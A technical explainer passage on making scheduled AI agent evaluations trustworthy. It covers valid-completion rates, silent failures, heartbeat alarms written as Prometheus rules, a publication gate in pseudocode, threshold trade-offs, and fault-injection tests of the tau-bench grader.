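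An output file is weak evidence too, since it may be left over from yesterday or only half written. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents produce documents and other files. They counted an attempt as properly delivered only if it produced a newly copied file at a path the task specified. A scheduled evaluation can apply the same rule by requiring its results file to contain tonight's run identifier.

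### Valid completion and its limits

Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate agents that fail at a task from agents that never finish properly. They combined several models with four scaffolds (which they call harnesses), ran each combination four times on every task, and analysed 52,168 attempts in total. For each attempt they asked two yes-or-no questions:

- N = 1 if the attempt ended normally, otherwise 0
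- V = 1 if it left something the grader could evaluate, otherwise 0

An attempt is a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something to grade, whether or not the answers are correct. The valid-completion rate is the number of valid completions divided by the number of scheduled attempts. If 12 of 200 scheduled attempts crash and another 8 end normally but leave nothing to grade, the rate is 180 / 200, or 90%.

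The two kinds of loss need different repairs. When attempts end abnormally, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at timeouts, recovery from errors and the agent's use of the scaffold's interface. When attempts end normally but leave nothing to grade, they suggest looking at the final submission step.

A run can have a high valid completion rate and still score very badly. On ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work, the model Kimi K2.7 completed all 400 attempts validly in the Codex CLI scaffold but scored only 11.96 out of 100. In OpenCode, another scaffold, it completed 88% of attempts and scored 70.36. When the researchers examined the records, they found that in 6.75% of the Codex CLI attempts, the model's reasoning included a planned action but its reply contained neither an action nor any text. Those attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this problem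 can't explain most of the gap. A team could tell from the 100% rate that the run had executed, but would still have to find out why it scored so low.

A low rate of valid completion doesn't make the results worthless. In the DeepAgents scaffold, Kimi K2.7 validly completed only 53.25% of its ClawMark attempts but still scored 58.65. Almost a third of that score came from attempts that ended abnormally. On a set of 45 hard SWE-bench problems, 25 attempts across all the main combinations fixed the bug and then ended abnormally.

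The valid-completion rate also differs from the completion rate used so far, mainly in how timeouts are counted. Zhang and colleagues count a Terminal-Bench attempt that times out as invalid, whereas Buchanan and colleagues grade it. A team can choose either definition but must use it consistently.

### Failures that look normal

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a measurement as blind to a failure if its values look like those of a working system while the system is failing, and no other signal in use reveals the difference. A chart that repeats yesterday's 80% because today's run never executed meets both conditions if the team monitors only the score.

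Bajaj distinguishes structural blindness, where none of the available signals could reveal the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable check is possible but nobody has installed it. Missed runs usually fall under incidental blindness, because a team can detect them by comparing the schedule with the time of the last run.

To find out how common silent failures are, Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems, academic papers and the press. Nineteen of them (53%) were silent, meaning no alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The dataset also contains 14 invented composites, which Bajaj excludes from this figure.

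Five of the 19 are evaluation failures, and Bajaj's definition makes that whole class silent, because the broken part is the measurement itself. Without them, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents were silent, or 45%. (The paper's abstract attributes this property to a different class, operational failures, which contains no public incidents at all.)

The 53% figure has other weaknesses. Bajaj, the paper's only author, labelled all the incidents. A second engineer sorted 20 of them into the same classes as Bajaj, but the paper reports no similar check of the "silent" labels. The sources favour cases that caused serious harm, and they include the inquiry into Horizon, a British Post Office accounting system from 1999 that is not a language model. They can't include failures that nobody discovered. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that silent failures are common among public incidents,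 but it can't be used as the probability that a team will overlook a missed run.

### An alarm for something that did not happen

To catch a run that never started, a team needs an alarm that goes off when an expected signal, called a heartbeat, doesn't arrive. Most alarms respond instead to a signal that does arrive, such as an error message or a low score. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, monitors its own scheduled jobs with heartbeats. Each job sends one when it succeeds, and an alert fires if none arrives within the set interval. GitLab monitors jobs that fail to start separately from those that start and don't finish, which helps whoever receives the alert decide where to look.

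For a scheduled evaluation, the quantity to monitor is the age of the last valid run:

- Age = current time − finish time of the last valid run
- Raise an alarm if age > interval + allowance

The interval is the planned time between runs, and the allowance covers normal delays. Without the allowance, the alarm would fire whenever a run took slightly longer than the one before. Robust Perception's *idempotent cron jobs are operable cron jobs* recommends using the longest likely running time as the allowance for a daily job, and its example alerts after 26 hours.

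Suppose the nightly suite starts at 02:00, normally takes one hour and never takes more than two. Monday's run is valid and finishes at 03:00. Then the scheduler fails, and neither Tuesday's nor Wednesday's run starts. The table compares the 26-hour limit with a longer limit of 50 hours.

| Time | Age of the last valid run | 26-hour limit | 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:00, run due | 23 hours | No alarm | No alarm |
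| Tuesday 03:00, usual finish | 24 hours | No alarm | No alarm |
| Just after Tuesday 05:00 | 26 hours | Alarm | No alarm |
| Wednesday 03:00, usual finish | 48 hours | Alarm | No alarm |
| Just after Wednesday 05:00 | 50 hours | Alarm | Alarm |

The 50-hour limit follows the advice in Prometheus' *Alerting*, the guidance for a widely used open-source monitoring system. It recommends allowing enough time for at least two full runs, so that a single failure doesn't require human intervention. Its example is a ten-hour limit for a job that runs every four hours and takes an hour. For the nightly suite, the same calculation gives 2 × (24 + 1) = 50 hours.

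Allowing time for two runs before alerting is sensible for a job that can catch up later, but an evaluation of a hosted model can't. An alert at 05:00 on Tuesday leaves time to run the suite that day. A team can also use both limits, sending an ordinary message after 26 hours and an urgent one after 50. For teams that can't tolerate one failed run, Prometheus suggests running the job more often.

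The finish time in the formula must be when the model's answers arrived. If the team uses the time when a script last updated the database, a stale result will look new every morning. A backfill must not make a result look new by giving it an invented date, either.

### Setting the alarm in Prometheus

Prometheus normally collects numbers by contacting programs while they run. A nightly job has usually ended by the time anyone asks, so it sends its numbers to a companion program, the Pushgateway, which keeps them. The evaluation can send the finish time of each valid run this way. Two rules then cover most absences:

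```
time() - eval_last_valid_run{suite="nightly"} > 26 * 3600

absent(eval_last_valid_run{suite="nightly"})
```

The first rule calculates the age in seconds and compares it with 26 hours. It works only if a finish time exists. If the suite has never completed a valid run, or the Pushgateway has lost its data, the query returns nothing. Grafana Labs' *missing data* explains that Prometheus doesn't fire an alert in that case.

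The second rule deals with that case. According to Prometheus' *Query functions*, absent() returns 1 when no matching data exists and nothing otherwise. The function absent_over_time() does the same for a whole period, such as the last hour. The second rule can't replace the first, because the Pushgateway keeps the old finish time long after the job has stopped running. The data still exists, so absent() returns nothing.

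Each suite and model needs its own absence rule because, as Robust Perception points out, Prometheus has no record of which data should exist. A single rule for all suites would not fire if one suite disappeared while others still reported, since some matching data would remain. The safest approach is to generate the rules from the scheduler's own list, so that every new suite automatically gets an alarm.

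Rules can also stop working when a team changes its monitoring software. Elasticsearch, a search and analytics system, also has an absent_over_time() function, but Elastic's *Range vector functions* says that this version examines only series already in the data, so it can't flag one that is entirely absent. A rule copied into Elasticsearch would run without errors but never fire for a suite that had never reported.

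The monitor may fail at the same time as the evaluations, particularly if both run on the same cluster. The Prometheus documentation recommends checks from outside the system, including a test that an alert sent from the Pushgateway reaches someone's email.

### A gate before the chart

An alarm alerts the team to a missing run, but a dashboard can still plot a zero in its place. A publication gate is a short program that controls what the chart may show. It compares the manifest with an expected record taken from the schedule, so the check works even if the run left no output.

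```
# Call this when the run ends or its deadline passes,
# whichever comes first.

function gate(expected, manifest, trials):
    if manifest is missing
       or manifest.run_id != expected.run_id:
        return "no result", score = none

    valid = trials where
        run_id == expected.run_id
        and start time is within expected.window
        and task is in expected.tasks
        and a transcript exists
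        and outcome is "pass" or "fail"
    keep only the first valid trial of each task

    if valid is empty:
        return "no result", score = none

    score = passes in valid / number of valid trials
    completion = number of valid trials / number of expected.tasks

    if manifest has no finish time or completion < threshold:
        return "partial", score
    return "valid", score
```

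With a threshold of 98%, the gate handles the four kinds of data point from the first example as follows.

| State | What the gate finds | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| True zero | 200 valid outcomes and no passes | "valid", 0% |
| Missing result | No manifest, or no valid outcomes | "no result", no score |
| Stale result | Yesterday's run identifier | "no result", no score |
| Partial run | 150 valid outcomes, 120 of them passes | "partial", 80% |

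A zero can reach the chart only if at least one trial produced a valid wrong answer. The charting software must leave a gap when the score is empty, because filling the gap with a zero would bring back the false zeros that the gate removes. A partial score needs a different symbol and its bounds, which are 60% and 85% in the last row. Automatic responses to a low score, such as PRISM's rewriting of prompts, should run only when the result is marked "valid".

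The gate relies on the harness to label outcomes correctly, so it would have accepted SecEval's stored error messages. It also can't detect grader errors.

### How complete is complete enough?

The threshold for missing trials should depend on the smallest decline the team wants to detect. If a fraction m of the trials is missing, the score is off by m times the difference between the pass rate of the remaining trials and the rate the missing ones would have had. For example, if 5% of trials are missing and would have passed 40% of the time, compared with 80% for the others, the published score is 2 points too high. That error is tolerable if the team is looking for 10-point drops, but it could hide a 2-point drop.

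A strict threshold rejects more runs, which can set off the age alarm even when runs happen on schedule, because the alarm counts only valid runs. The table assumes that each of the 200 trials has an independent 1% chance of ending in an infrastructure error and that nobody reruns the lost trials.

| Threshold | Missing trials allowed | Nights a year with an alarm, 26-hour limit | Nights a year with an alarm, 50-hour limit | Gap between the bounds at the threshold |
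|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | About 316 | About 274 | 0 points |
| 99% | 2 | About 118 | About 38 | 1 point |
| 98% | 4 | About 19 | About 1 | 2 points |
| 95% | 10 | Almost none | Almost none | 5 points |

At a threshold of 99%, the team would get alarms almost every third morning and soon stop reading them. A threshold of 98% with the patient limit produces one such alarm a year, but the team then detects a real scheduler failure a day later. Rerunning the lost trials before applying the gate would remove most of these alarms without loosening the threshold. The exact threshold matters less if errors come in bursts, as they seemed to for Järviniemi and colleagues, because most nights are then either nearly complete or far below the threshold.

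Partial runs can also delay the discovery of a real decline. If the model gets worse on a night with many errors, a score alarm that accepts only valid runs won't fire until the next valid run. The team can start investigating at once if the bounds show that the missing trials can't explain the drop.

A threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the DeepAgents scaffold on the same 45 SWE-bench problems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 80.56% of attempts validly and Kimi K2.7 completed 25.56%. If a provider replaced a model with one that ended more attempts abnormally, every run might fall below the threshold, and the gate would withhold the results that showed the change. A series of partial runs therefore deserves its own investigation.

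Timeouts cause a similar problem. GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI solved 60.39% of Terminal-Bench 2 attempts, more than any of the 16 main combinations of models and scaffolds, but its valid-completion rate was 72.47%. A gate requiring 95% by that definition would have rejected its results. The threshold should therefore apply to infrastructure errors, and the team should report the agent's own timeouts separately.

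### Testing the checks by breaking things

A check that has never raised an alarm may be broken. Software engineers test for this with fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose to see whether the checks detect it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) applied this method to the grader of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers by changing records in a database. The grader runs a reference solution, compares the resulting database with the one the agent left, and checks that the agent's replies contained certain information.

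Chen wrote eight checks. Five test whether grading is stable. For example, grading an attempt twice must give the same verdict, and the order of grading must not matter. The other three use cases where the correct verdict is known. An agent that does nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must both pass.

He then created 21 faulty versions of the grader, covering seven types of fault, and tried each on the benchmark's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial set, for a total of 63 combinations. In six of these, his tests couldn't show that the faulty grader behaved differently from the original, so the main result covers the other 57.

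| Fault in the grader | Combinations | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 | 9 |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | 9 | 9 |
| Doesn't restore the list of recorded actions | 9 | 9 |
| Gives verdicts that depend on the order of grading | 9 | 9 |
| Passes everything | 9 | 6 |
| Ignores the database | 7 | 7 |
| Rejects acceptable spellings | 5 | 5 |
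| Total | 57 | 54 |

Including the six unclear combinations, the checks detected 56 of 63, and they raised no false alarms on the correct grader. The three misses were the same faulty grader on each target, a version that suppressed its own internal errors. One check was supposed to test what happens after such an error, but because no error appeared, it recorded the test as "not applicable", and no other check caught the fault. A publication gate could have the same weakness. If it can't read the manifest or count the trials, it should return "no result" instead of skipping the check.

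The first fault in the table happened in practice. The benchmark's grader ran the reference solution in the database and left it there. This did no harm in the benchmark's own software, which reads the verdict only once. But Chen's harness graded each attempt again after the session ended, when the database already held the correct solution, so an agent that said goodbye without doing anything could pass.

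In his 4,320 attempts, the fault had raised the success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. It added about 34 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but 25 for Qwen3.7-Plus, so DeepSeek seemed level with Qwen at the top. After the correction, it was almost 9 points behind. Every attempt had a verdict, so neither a completion rate nor the gate would have revealed the fault.

Chen couldn't repeat the attempts, because the provider offers no permanent model versions. He could recover the correct scores only because he had stored every action the agents took. He replayed the actions on a clean database and graded the result. The replay reproduced all 33,402 stored tool responses exactly, which is strong evidence that it was accurate.

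The detection rate applies only to faults Chen designed, and unknown faults may be harder to catch. Two of the three targets share the same grading code. Chen couldn't make the method work on a second benchmark because that benchmark creates its reference result only inside its own program.

A team can also check whether each stored record contains enough evidence for its score. Chen's review of related work describes one such audit, in which Gao and Zhou (2026) examined 300 completed records from a later version of the benchmark's retail tasks. Only one record lacked evidence of the final state, but in 24 the verdict disagreed with the recorded actions. If P of N records support a pass and U are unclear, Gao and Zhou report a range from P / N to (P + U) / N, the same calculation as the bounds for missing trials.

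The faults in Chen's study are all in the grader, so his results don't show how well a team would detect a missed or stale run. But the method extends easily to the rest of the pipeline. A team can replace the model with a small program that returns prepared answers, then check that each fault has the expected effect. Replacing the model makes the tests nearly free.

| What the team does | What the gate should return | Should the age alarm fire? |
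|---|---|---|
| Switches off the schedule for one night | "no result" | Yes, after 26 hours |
| Kills the worker after 150 trials | "partial" | Yes, after 26 hours |
| Replaces tonight's files with last night's | "no result" | Yes, after 26 hours |
| Returns a provider error to every request | "no result" | Yes, after 26 hours |
| Returns errors to 3 of the 200 requests | "valid", based on 197 trials | No |
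| Returns a wrong answer to every request | "valid", 0% | No |

The last two rows test whether the gate rejects too many runs. A gate that rejected every unusual night would pass the first four tests, but it would also hide a night when the model really failed everything. The team should repeat the tests after each change to the scheduler, the harness or the monitoring software, and keep their results out of the real chart.
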